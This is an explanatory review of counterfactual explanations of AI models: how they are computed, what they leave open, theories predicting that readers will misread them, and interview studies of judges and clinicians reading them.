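# Do domain experts read counterfactual explanations of AI models as their designers intend?

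## What a counterfactual explanation says and what it leaves open

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a model's input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, a bank's software rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is "With an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan." The best-known version of the idea comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They liked that it tells the applicant something useful without revealing the software's inner workings. Researchers have since used such explanations with models that advise judges about defendants and models that estimate a patient's risk of disease. Some of the intended readers are therefore domain experts, such as judges or physicians, who are trained in the field where the model is used but often not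 in machine learning.

It takes experiments to find out whether those experts read the explanation as its designer intends, and the experiments need a standard to compare the experts' readings against. That standard is the intended reading, which includes only what the designer means a user to conclude from the explanation. Designers of counterfactual explanations mean users to conclude rather little from them.

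Here, a model is a rule that turns an input into an output. A computer has usually worked out the rule from past cases. The input consists of features, which are single items of information such as age, income or heart rate. Suppose a college uses a model to predict which applicants will finish a course. The model uses two features, the applicant's grade on an entrance test (a) and her years of work experience (b). It computes a score of 2a + b and outputs "pass" if the score is at least 10. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 1 scores 9, so the model outputs "fail".

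"Had b been 2, you would have passed" is a correct counterfactual explanation of her result, since 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. "Had a been 4.5, you would have passed" is equally correct. The first draws her attention to her work history and the second to her test, but nothing in the model makes either one the real explanation.

### How the program picks a sentence

The usual recipe for choosing is a small optimisation problem. Write x for the actual input, f for the model and y′ for the output that the explanation is to reach. Among all the inputs x′ that give that output, the program returns the one closest to x:

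minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

The symbol d is a distance measure, a formula for how far apart two inputs are. In the college example, x is the pair (4, 1), y′ is "pass", and the candidates are all the pairs (a, b) for which 2a + b is at least 10. There are infinitely many candidates, including (4, 2), (4.5, 1), (3, 4) and (5, 0). The last of these gives the applicant less experience than she really has.

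When a model has few features, a program can try the combinations of feature values. For larger models, Wachter and colleagues start from a random x′ and adjust it step by step, with one penalty for distance from x and another for missing the target output. They raise the second penalty until the output is close enough to the target. Different starting points can lead to different counterfactuals. They suggest giving users several, because the closest one may not be the most helpful.

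Designers generally want the change to be sparse, meaning that few features differ, and proximate, meaning that the values stay near the original ones. Sparsity is mostly for the reader's benefit, since a sentence that names one or two features is easier to convey and understand. The idea of proximity is older and comes from the philosophy of counterfactuals, where "if things had been otherwise" refers to the closest possible world, the one that differs least from ours. Proximity also makes the explanation more informative. The applicant would certainly have passed with a grade of 5 and ten years' experience, but telling her so would teach her almost nothing.

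Both demands still leave the designer to decide what counts as close, and that decision can settle which sentence the applicant reads.

| What the designer chooses | Nearest passing input | What the applicant reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add up the raw changes | a = 4.5, b = 1 | Had your grade been 4.5, you would have passed |
| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | a = 4.4, b = 1.2 | Had your grade been 4.4 and your experience 1.2 years, you would have passed |
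| Divide each change by the feature's typical spread (say 0.5 for grades, 2 for years), then add up | a = 4, b = 2 | Had you had two years' experience, you would have passed |
| Allow only experience to change | a = 4, b = 2 | Had you had two years' experience, you would have passed |
| Allow only the grade to change | a = 4.5, b = 1 | Had your grade been 4.5, you would have passed |

The third row follows the measure that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice. For each feature k they take the size of the change and divide it by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median gap between people's values and the middle value:

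d(x, x′) = sum over k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

A change to a feature that varies a lot from person to person therefore counts for less. In the example, the explanation changes experience instead of the grade when the spread of experience is more than twice that of the grade. Adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the explanation sparse.

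Scaling each feature by its spread in the data is a sensible default, but it also determines how large a change in test grade counts as equal to a year of work. That ratio may have little to do with how hard either change would be for this applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists premises that people easily overlook, including that one can put features on a common scale just by looking at the training data.

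The effect also appears on real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance exam score (the LSAT) and their race, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a slightly above-average prediction, the answer depended on the distance measure. Plain Euclidean distance cut the grade-point average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score, while the measure with the MAD weights left the grade-point average alone and lowered the exam score from 39 to 34. Plain Euclidean distance also gave another student a grade-point average of −1.6, which shows that a nearby input can be impossible.

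Later researchers have not agreed on how to measure distance. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists about six families of distance measures in use and notes that the choice significantly affects results. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, find that existing methods still differ mainly in how they define closeness.

Amgoud and Cooper also show how weak the usual statement is. They distinguish necessary reasons ("if it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different") from sufficient ones ("if it were the case that E ..."), and prove that the standard distance-based methods all produce the weakest sort of sufficient reason, which need only separate the actual case from one other case. In their toy example, a model picks an outing for a friend based on the weather and her favourite activity. On a freezing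 day, it picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading, but would have picked the mountains if she liked skiing. On a mild day, however, it picks the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing, so the model does not follow a general rule that skiers go to the mountains.

The college sentence is just as local. Two years' experience is enough if her grade is 4, but with a grade of 3 she would score 8 and still fail. Wachter and colleagues' definition includes the condition that all other variables stay constant, but the short sentence shown to users usually omits it.

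A feature attribution, the other common kind of explanation, scores how much each feature contributed to an output. For the applicant's 9 points, a simple attribution would credit her grade with 8 and her experience with 1. It would show which feature weighs more, but not what would have produced a pass. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) stresses that a feature with a large weight may not affect the decision at all. For example, an applicant with a grade of 6 and eleven years' experience scores 23, and 11 of those points come from experience, but she would pass without any. A counterfactual gives a change that flips the output but doesn't rank the features. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) connects the two by measuring how necessary a feature is, changing it alone and counting how often the output flips. But that takes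 many counterfactuals, and a user normally sees one or a few.

### Three purposes, three intended readings

Designers have used counterfactual explanations for different purposes, so whether someone has read one correctly depends on what its designer meant it to do.

One purpose is to show how sensitive the model is. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) prepared counterfactuals for this purpose, using a risk score that some US judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. A judge who learned that a single prior conviction separated "high risk" from "low risk" might look into that conviction. If small edits to the record moved the result up and down, the judge might give the score less weight. The judge is meant to learn how the model behaves near this case. In the college example, an admissions officer should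 conclude that the applicant failed narrowly and perhaps read her file. Either of the two sentences would support that conclusion, and both together would support it better.

Treating a counterfactual as recourse, meaning what a person could do to get a different decision, requires a much stronger reading. The applicant would take it as advice to get another year's experience and apply again. That advice is good only if she can get the experience, if doing so leaves her grade unchanged, and if the college still uses the same model next year. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* also names the first and last of these conditions, that the change maps onto a real action and that the model is stable over time. Wachter and colleagues recognized the difficulty. They put the word "advice" in quotation marks and warned that someone who changes career to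 raise her income may also alter other inputs. One remedy they suggested was for companies to promise by contract to give the better outcome to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

The third purpose is to give someone grounds to contest a decision. The reader is then meant to conclude that the decision depended on this entry and that it is worth checking. If the applicant has worked for two years but the college recorded one, she has grounds to contest the decision and need not change anything about her life. She also does not have to check every item the college holds on her.

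European law has moved towards this use. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice found that the GDPR does contain a "genuine right to an explanation". Where a decision is fully automated, the main purpose of that right is to let people give their view and contest the result. The case arose after a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The judges added that the Austrian court could find it enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The ruling therefore permits something like a counterfactual explanation in credit profiling but does not require one.

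These purposes conflict when a designer decides which features may change. For recourse, it makes sense to lock whatever a person cannot alter, and *ACE* (2025), a method for generating counterfactuals, keeps features such as age and gender fixed for that reason. But someone who wants to contest a decision may need a counterfactual that changes one of the locked features. Of the five students Wachter and colleagues show in the law school example, two are Black, and their final counterfactuals changed their race to white as well as their exam scores. This is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. If the designers had locked race, the explanations would have hidden that dependence without removing it from the network. Wachter and colleagues state explicitly that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

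### Five conclusions the sentence does not license

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) use the term "unspecified information" for what an explanation does not settle, though a reader may think it does. "Had b been 2, you would have passed" means that this model would have output "pass" if b had been 2 instead of 1 and everything else had stayed the same. A reader could easily draw any of the following conclusions, none of which the sentence supports.

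1. That the case has changed. The applicant still has one year's experience. An officer who takes the 2 for a correction to her file, or for news about her, has misread it.

2. That the named feature matters most. Experience supplies 1 of her 9 points, and the grade supplies the other 8. Experience got into the sentence because of a distance measure or a locked feature. Xuan and colleagues treat importance as the main piece of unspecified information in a counterfactual.

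3. That the feature causes the outcome in the world. Wachter and colleagues compare the model to a person with beliefs, which need not match reality, and say that one can state what would change those beliefs without knowing any causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, point out that most models capture correlations, so a feature may even be an effect of the thing it predicts. One of their examples is a model that would have predicted a higher salary for a man had he rented a penthouse.

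4. That changing the feature would help the person. Another year at work might get the applicant a pass, if the college keeps the model and her grade still stands. It might do nothing for her chances of finishing the course, which is presumably what she wants.

5. That the prediction is correct. The sentence follows from the formula and the pass mark alone. If the college had picked the formula out of a hat, the same sentence would be just as true, and it would still be no evidence about whether she would have finished.

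## Why theory predicts misreadings

Researchers had reason to expect readers to draw those conclusions before anyone had tested many readers. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation included any test with users, and about 7% tested the specific properties of the method they proposed. Most of the early arguments that people would read these explanations differently than intended therefore came from psychology, law, philosophy and the study of conversation. Each argument implies a prediction that a study could disprove.

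### "If only" and causes

Someone who says "if only I had left earlier, I would have caught the train" is normally explaining why she missed it. Psychologists have found that people regularly use such sentences to express causes. Tešić and Hahn describe an example in which a runner sprains an ankle, takes painkiller A, suffers fatigue as a side effect and loses the race. People who know of a painkiller B with no side effects judge that A caused the loss. If B also causes fatigue, they blame A less, even though A had the same effect on the runner in both versions.

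Psychological research was originally used to argue for counterfactual explanations. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the social science of explanation and concluded that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. A counterfactual explanation includes a foil, such as "pass" instead of "fail". Warren and colleagues add that people who hear a counterfactual look at several pictures on a screen, while people who hear a plain causal statement look at one. Counterfactuals therefore suit a designer who wants readers to compare the actual case with a near alternative. But Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, drew on the same psychology to warn that some counterfactuals help people understand less than others.

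A reader who is used to taking "if only" as a causal claim may read a counterfactual explanation the same way, although the model has only learned correlations. If so, people who read a counterfactual about a feature should rate that feature as a stronger real-world cause than people who saw the same prediction without the explanation. The argument fails if both groups give the same ratings.

People also choose counterfactuals differently from programs. Warren and colleagues note that people who imagine how an accident could have gone otherwise rarely alter continuous quantities such as time or speed, whereas most programs treat continuous features, such as credit scores, like any others. Miller reports that people tend to pick out abnormal factors when they explain something. A physician used to colleagues' explanations might then assume that a counterfactual includes heart rate because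 it is unusual, when it may be there only because altering it required the smallest change that would affect the prediction.

The foil can also differ. Miller suggests that someone who asks why a patient was diagnosed with glaucoma may be comparing the patient with a typical healthy person. The program compares the patient with the nearest input on the other side of the threshold, which could be another borderline patient. Researchers could test both points by showing physicians cases where the named value is normal and asking whether it is abnormal.

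### Features and actions

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan focus mostly on recourse. To illustrate their argument, suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of dollars to seven times their years in their current job, and approves the loan if the score is at least 66. An applicant with an income of $45,000 and two years in her job scores 59. She would reach 66 with an income of $52,000, or with a third year in the job.

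Suppose she reads the sentence about income. To act on it, she could ask for a raise, work more hours or find another employer, and these take different amounts of time and effort. Barocas and colleagues point out that people often need knowledge of the field and a rough causal model of it to work out which actions would change a feature.

She may also assume that her income can change while everything else stays the same. If she takes a new job at $55,000, she earns more than the income given in the explanation, but her years in the job drop to zero. She now scores 55, which is worse than before. If she stays in her current job and gets a $4,000 raise after six months, she scores 66.5 and gets the loan with a smaller raise than the one in the explanation. She could not learn from the sentence about income that length of employment also counts.

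Feature scaling matters here, as it did in the college example. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000. Even if both lenders use the same scoring rule, the applicant's missing $7,000 counts as 1.4 years for the first, whose explanation would name her job, and as 0.7 years for the second, whose explanation would name her income.

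A physician who reads "had the blood pressure been 130, the risk would have been low" has to take similar steps to act on it. She has to think of a treatment, know what else it changes, and judge whether the drop in pressure is a small change for this patient. If readers skip these steps, we would expect them to approve of plans that reach the named value but make another feature worse. A researcher could test this by showing people the income sentence and asking whether the $55,000 job would get the applicant her loan. If most of them first ask what else the lender counts, this worry is exaggerated.

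### Which alternative is closest

Designers borrowed the phrase "closest possible world" from philosophy. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity* (2022) points out that Lewis offered an intuitive notion of similarity but no metric.

What counts as similar depends on the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), revised in 2025, gives an example in which Caesar is in charge during the Korean War. It sounds right to say that he would have used the atom bomb if the discussion is about his brutality, but better to say that he would have used catapults if it is about his choice of weapons.

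Overall resemblance can also give the wrong answer. Suppose President Nixon had a button that launched nuclear missiles and never pressed it. Most people would agree that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Kit Fine made this objection in 1975. Lewis replied with a ranked list of what matters for similarity, which put avoiding large breaches of natural law first and approximate resemblance in particular facts last. In computer science, *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) turns Lewis's similarity into a distance between inputs, in the simplest case the number of features that differ. This distance seems closer to the overall resemblance Fine objected to than to Lewis's later list.

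Other philosophers don't rely on similarity. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) bases explanation on relationships that stay stable under interventions, which are changes to one thing made in such a way that any effect on a second thing must come through the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, so the reading predicts storms without causing them. For a model that forecasts storms from barometer readings, "had the reading been higher, the forecast would have been fair" could be correct, even though moving the dial by hand would change only the forecast, not the weather.

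These accounts can give different results in a clinic. Suppose a model rates a feverish patient with a heart rate of 120 as high risk, and a program finds that a heart rate of 90 would have changed the output to "low risk". A clinician could imagine that alternative in at least three ways.

| How the reader imagines a heart rate of 90 | What happens to the fever and the infection |
| --- | --- |
| Replace one number in the input, as the program does | The recorded temperature stays at 39.5°C, and nothing happens to the patient |
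| Intervene, for instance with a drug that slows the heart | The infection is still there |
| Think of the most similar patient whose heart beats at 90 | The infection has probably cleared, and the fever with it |

Only the first reading is intended. A physician has good reason to think in the other two ways, because she deals with treatment and recovery all day. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that no standpoint for ranking alternatives is neutral, and that people with different standpoints may rank them differently. Wachter and colleagues had already accepted that the right distance measure depends on the case. They suggested, for example, that a program could keep an alternative realistic by calculating the combined impact of a change in income and a change of career.

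To check whether this matters in practice, a researcher could ask physicians what else would be different about the patient with a heart rate of 90. If the argument is right, many will say that the temperature would be lower too. Those who answer "nothing" are reading the sentence as the program computes it.

### Relevance

Paul Grice's 1975 theory of conversation assumes that speakers cooperate by trying to be truthful, clear and relevant, and to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Listeners rely on this to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks what a friend thought of the food, hears that it was "certainly healthy", and gathers that the friend did not enjoy it.

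Miller, following the psychologist Denis Hilton, treats explanation as a kind of conversation. In one experiment he describes, participants read a police report about a man called George who had assaulted someone at school, then explained the assault to another person. They chose different causes depending on whether they thought the listener already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight. A listener who expects this tailoring will assume that the cause she hears is the one she needed to know, but a program that chooses counterfactuals by minimising their distance from the original input does not tailor them to what she knows.

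Suppose a judge wants to know how dangerous a defendant is and reads that one fewer conviction would have changed the risk score. She would naturally take this as information about the defendant, because that makes it relevant to her question. According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), listeners in any conversation accept the first interpretation that meets their expectations of relevance, which may be the wrong one if their background assumptions differ from the speaker's.

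*Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) found that users of the voice assistant Alexa extended these expectations to it, and that relevance was particularly important to them. People may not do the same with a line of text on a judge's screen, which is less like a conversation, although Miller argues that the same principles apply to visual explanations.

The most useful evidence comes from outside AI research. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions, expecting higher grades from the David who studied 3 hours and lower grades from the one who studied 31. Apparently they assumed that the facts were there for a reason. In a follow-up, researchers told some participants that the facts had been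 chosen at random, and the effect disappeared.

That suggests a simple experiment in which researchers show two groups of experts the same counterfactual, but tell only one group that a distance formula selected the feature. If experts overrate the feature because they assume it was chosen for its relevance, the group that knows about the formula should overrate it less. If both groups overrate it equally, the misreading must have another source.

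Readers may also be more easily misled when the source seems neutral. Miller describes a study in which people read an account of a car accident from either a bystander or the driver. They later recalled the account's false presuppositions as facts if it came from the bystander, but not if it came from the driver. Experts who regard software as impartial could make the same mistake.

### Filling in the gaps

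In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) judge an explanation by what the reader ends up believing. It succeeds if the reader's understanding of the model stays consistent with further observations of its behaviour. They argue that people understand a machine's behaviour much as they understand a person's, through how it represents the world and what led it to represent the world that way.

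In their example, debris on a self-driving car's camera leads the software to misidentify a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign. The car then hits a bump at 50 km/h, goes off the road and hits a wall. The debris matters because it changed how the software represented the sign, whereas the bump contributed to the crash without affecting that representation. If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, people may fill it in incorrectly.

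The counterfactual in the college example gives a feature and a contrast, two years of work instead of one, but doesn't explain what the years stand for. An admissions officer might guess that the model rewards maturity, and so expect a pass for someone with the same grade, one year of work and three years of travel. The model counts only years of work, so it would output "fail". If Jacovi and colleagues are right, readers' mistakes about new cases should follow from their own guesses. A researcher could test this by asking readers for their guess first and their predictions afterwards. If the two were unrelated, that would be evidence against the theory.

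Jacovi and colleagues also report that domain experts and AI experts, like the general public, attribute human-like representations to AI. One study they cite found this among computer science students learning AI. The effect was stronger when the explanation was in natural language, as counterfactual explanations usually are.

Readers may not notice that they have filled anything in. One version of this is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of things like zips, locks and helicopters. The ratings started high, but fell after people tried to give a step-by-step explanation, and fell again after they were asked a question such as how to pick a lock.

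A short counterfactual is easy to understand, and a reader could mistake that ease for an understanding of the model. If so, experts should rate their understanding of the model highly after reading one, then lower that rating once they have to predict the model's output for new cases. If their initial ratings matched how well they later predicted, that would be evidence that they had not made this mistake.

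### Does expertise protect readers?

Domain experts might avoid many of these mistakes because they already know what causes what. A meteorologist knows that a barometer does not cause the weather, and a physician knows that bringing down a fever does not cure the infection. Experts also know which values they can change and what else would change with them, which Barocas and colleagues say people need to know. They might even agree on which alternatives are close. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that people share a causal picture because they all experience the same world. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* calls this argument speculative, but it is more plausible for physicians with the same training than for people in general.

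But a cardiologist can understand what causes heart disease and still be wrong about how a model uses heart rate. When she reads that a lower heart rate would have changed the output, she can probably think of several mechanisms that the explanation doesn't mention, while a layperson may think of none. She is also used to explanations from colleagues, who do choose what to mention because it is relevant.

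Expertise could make readers less likely to misread a counterfactual as a causal claim, or more likely, by helping them think of a mechanism. In the first case, a counterfactual should shift experts' causal beliefs less than laypeople's, whatever the feature. In the second, it should shift experts' beliefs more than laypeople's when the feature has a plausible mechanism and less when it does not. Testing this would require both experts and laypeople, and features with and without a plausible mechanism.

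Theory cannot show how often experts misread counterfactual explanations. Much of the evidence behind these arguments comes from people assessing runners, students and zips, which cannot be used to estimate an error rate for judges. Theory also cannot show whether the misreadings do harm. A physician who wrongly believes that heart rate matters most to the model may still order the same tests and give the same treatment.

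## Think-aloud interviews with judges

The most direct evidence on how domain experts read counterfactual explanations comes from a 2022 think-aloud study of eight sitting US state judges. Yacoby and colleagues gave the judges explanations of a risk score and asked them to say what they were thinking as they decided whether to release a series of defendants before trial. This method lets researchers hear a misreading as it happens, even one they hadn't thought to test for.

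### The score and its explanations

All eight judges worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system developed by the US philanthropy Arnold Ventures. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts, lists the nine factors the PSA uses: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, previous misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, recent and older failures to appear in court, and any previous sentence to incarceration.

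Points from four of these factors give a score for the risk of missing a court date, and points from seven give a score for the risk of a new arrest. Both scores run from 1 to 6, with 6 the riskiest. A separate total determines whether the report carries a warning flag for violence. Each county writes its own table for turning the scores into a recommendation, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in different counties. Judges don't have to follow the recommendation.

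The PSA is much simpler than most models that researchers try to explain. APPR publishes the points for every factor, so a patient judge could work out a counterfactual by hand. The explanations in the study saved judges that arithmetic but did not reveal any unpublished rule.

Because there were only nine factors, Yacoby and colleagues could have their program check every combination instead of using a distance formula to choose one counterfactual. The program kept the combinations that were consistent, differed from the defendant's record by a single edit, and changed the recommendation. The judges saw the results in two boxes, one for changes that made the recommendation less restrictive and one for changes that made it more restrictive.

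The tutorial used an invented defendant called Jay McGrath, arrested for public intoxication. On a scale from A (release without conditions) to F (no release), the model recommended D, which meant a face-to-face meeting every two weeks and other checks. Any one of four edits to his case would have changed the recommendation.

| Change to McGrath's record | New recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| One recent failure to appear instead of two or more | B: one phone call a month and court reminders |
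| No previous sentence to incarceration | C: one face-to-face meeting a month, with other checks |
| Aged 21 or 22 instead of 23 or older | E: electronic monitoring or home detention, with weekly meetings |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offense | F: no release |

McGrath's date of birth shows that he turned 23 a month before his arrest. If the police had arrested him five weeks earlier, the model would have recommended electronic monitoring or home detention instead of fortnightly meetings. A judge who noticed this might reasonably wonder whether a birthday should matter so much, which is the kind of conclusion about the model's sensitivity that the researchers hoped for.

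The instructions also told judges that the boxes could help them understand the "importance" of each factor. This could lead to one of the misreadings from the first section, treating the boxes as a ranking. A judge who did so would have underrated McGrath's misdemeanor conviction, which counts towards both of his scores but appears in neither box.

### What the judges did

The judges had served between 3 and 26.5 years, with an average of 16.4. The researchers based the cases on records from an Iowa county, kept only men charged with non-violent offenses, and made up the names, birth dates and races. Each interview took place over Zoom and lasted about an hour. After a tutorial and three comprehension questions, the judge read a defendant's record and the model's recommendation and chose a release option. The judge then saw the counterfactuals and chose again. The judges completed an average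 of 4.4 of the six cases.

Before they saw any counterfactuals, most of the judges focused more on the charge and the record than on the scores. One judge, P7, said of the recommendations, "I never look at these". Another, P2, tended to accept a recommendation at either end of the scale but went back to the individual factors for anything in the middle. P4 went along with the recommendation for the sake of consistency if it was close to P4's own view.

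The judges almost always mistook the counterfactuals for real changes to the defendant's record and revised their decisions to match. P8, looking at a hypothetical version of a man who had missed two court dates, said, "I see that he's only got one failure to appear". Hypothetical pending charges caused particular trouble. P8 wanted to know what the charge was, a sensible question about a real charge, but this one did not exist, and the PSA treats all pending charges alike.

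The judges were even more confused when the two boxes pointed in opposite directions. A defendant's record can't have become both better and worse. P2 asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" P1 called it an impasse, and P3 asked whether to consider both listed changes together.

At this point the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed. The judges then stopped considering the counterfactuals. P6 asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?", which became the paper's title. P7 would still release the man if he was the same person as before. P8 also kept the original decision and felt more certain of it.

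Yacoby and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not alter the judges' decisions. That is true of the decisions judges made once they understood the explanations, but they did change their minds while they were misreading the explanations. When P4 realized the mistake, P4 could no longer remember the answers given for earlier cases, and said that the answers before and after each explanation should have been identical. The paper illustrates these changes with quotations but does not count how many decisions changed.

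The researchers warn that a judge who detained someone because of a hypothetical conviction, believing it was real, would probably violate the defendant's right to due process. A researcher was there to correct the mistake in the interviews. A defense lawyer might correct it in court, but there may be little time and sometimes no lawyer. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large US courts in 2022 and 2023. Release hearings there most often lasted about five minutes, and some took thirty seconds. In three of the four counties, judges complained that a shortage of public defenders frequently left defendants unrepresented.

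Only P4 described how a counterfactual could affect a decision. If a single change moved the recommendation a long way, say from B to E, P4 would worry that "the original recommendation is not restrictive enough". This is an odd conclusion, because a large jump shows that the model is sensitive near this case, not that the defendant is dangerous. But when the researchers asked about jumps of several steps in either direction, P4's reading was much closer to the one they had intended. P4 would wonder what was going on with the PSA and ask someone to explain it.

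P4 also saw a use for the counterfactuals in court. If a defendant had missed court dates more than two years ago but had since been through treatment and turned his life around, P4 might want to know what the model would recommend without those old failures to appear. The judge would already have a reason to discount a factor and would use the counterfactual to see what difference that makes.

### Explaining a counterfactual and using one

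After the first four interviews, Yacoby and colleagues suspected that their instructions might be to blame. They had not told the judges how to use the explanations, to avoid influencing them. For the other four judges, who came from a different state, they gave a live presentation with worked examples. They suggested, for instance, that a judge who didn't think McGrath's failures to appear should count for much could check what the model would recommend if there were fewer of them. They also asked the judges to explain the counterfactuals back to them.

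The paper says in one place that nearly all of the coached judges explained the counterfactuals well, and in another that all four did. But in the cases that followed, they too mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones, and ignored the counterfactuals once the researchers had corrected this mistake.

| What the judge had to do | Who managed it |
| --- | --- |
| Read a recommendation off the display | All eight, though half needed a second try at one of the three questions |
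| Explain what a counterfactual is | Nearly all of the four coached judges |
| Treat the change as hypothetical when deciding a case | None of them consistently, until a researcher corrected them |
| Use the counterfactual to assess the model | P4, when asked about large jumps |

The comprehension questions could not have revealed the main misreading. One was whether the model would rate McGrath as less risky if he had failed to appear only once in the past two years. The right answer is yes, but a judge who thinks that McGrath's record has changed will also say yes. From these questions alone, researchers would have concluded that all eight judges understood the explanations.

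Explaining a counterfactual back is a harder test, but the coached judges did this for a practice example, when they had no decision to make. When they had to decide about a defendant, they went back to treating everything on the screen as information about him. Evidently, people who know what a counterfactual is can still misread the next one they see.

A judge can avoid this mistake about the defendant and still not read the explanation as its designers intended. For example, one who knows that nothing has changed, and therefore moves on, learns nothing about the model.

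### How far to trust what the judges said

The study included only eight judges, some of them recruited through others, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the misreading is. But it shows that experienced judges can make it, even after a tutorial and when the screen describes the changes as hypothetical and the defendant as the same person. The researchers had not expected this and probably would not have found it with a questionnaire.

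The judges' accounts of why they decided as they did are less reliable. People are often wrong about their own reasoning, and judges may also want to play down a tool that they see as a threat to their independence. P3, for example, reported being asked to follow the PSA's recommendations so that researchers could evaluate it. This was a stronger instruction than the judges had received. One of the paper's authors had attended the training, where the instructors told judges that the final decision was theirs, but that nobody could evaluate the tool if they never followed it.

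A field experiment can measure judges' decisions without relying on their own accounts. In a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the judge the PSA's recommendations in some cases but not in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0). So the PSA can affect decisions, though apparently only a few.

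The Wisconsin result also suggests caution about the finding that correctly understood explanations changed nothing. Together, the eight judges completed about 35 cases. If seeing the recommendation had as small an effect on them as it did in Wisconsin, it would have changed about two of those decisions. An explanation of the recommendation could easily have an even smaller effect, too small to notice in 35 cases.

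The interviews also differed from court in that nobody's freedom depended on the answers and the judges had no lawyers to question. The researchers prompted judges who kept skipping part of the display and corrected those who seemed to be misreading it. Without this help, some judges might have ignored the counterfactuals from the start, and others might have noticed their mistake themselves.

### Why the judges reacted this way

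Yacoby and colleagues think the judges' legal training was the cause. Law students learn to ask whether a plaintiff would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted more carefully, which is a question about what someone could have done differently. The study's counterfactuals instead changed a defendant's criminal history, which was fixed by the time of the arrest. On this account, the judges first took the changes as real because they were not used to imagining a different past for a defendant, and then dismissed them because a different past had no bearing on their decision.

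One of the paper's own examples counts against this. In employment discrimination cases, a court may have to ask whether a manager would have made the same decision if the worker's race or gender had been different. A counterfactual explanation has the same form, since it changes a fact about a person and gives the decision that would have followed. Judges can evidently reason this way when they have to assess the decision-maker's conduct, but at a release hearing their job is to assess the defendant, not the PSA.

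The study had no comparison group without legal training, but later interviews with clinicians offer a limited comparison. In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) showed 11 Dutch clinicians a simple example of a counterfactual explanation. One objected that it meant looking at other patients instead of the current one, and that there was no obvious reason to consider this alternative out of so many. The first objection is almost the same as the judges', but it came from one clinician in a half-hour interview who had no case to decide.

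Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German clinicians who treat heart patients, mostly cardiologists, and showed them several counterfactuals for a patient at risk of sudden deterioration. Six of the 15 misunderstood or were unsure about some aspect of the counterfactuals. One misunderstanding was to read separate alternatives as a sequence, which resembles P3's question about whether to take two changes together. Legal training can't explain the clinicians' misreading. However, seven of the 15 also had trouble with a feature attribution, so part of the difficulty may be that the displays were unfamiliar. In another study, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians reported that they understood counterfactual explanations and were influenced by them.

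The design of the interviews may have caused the first misreading. A judge made a decision, clicked a button for additional information, and then had to say which option they would "now choose". People normally ask for a second decision because something relevant has changed. As the previous section explained, listeners tend to assume that what they hear is relevant to the question. Judges have particular reason to expect new facts, because at a release hearing they hear from a pretrial officer, a prosecutor and perhaps a defense lawyer, any of whom may tell them something new about the defendant.

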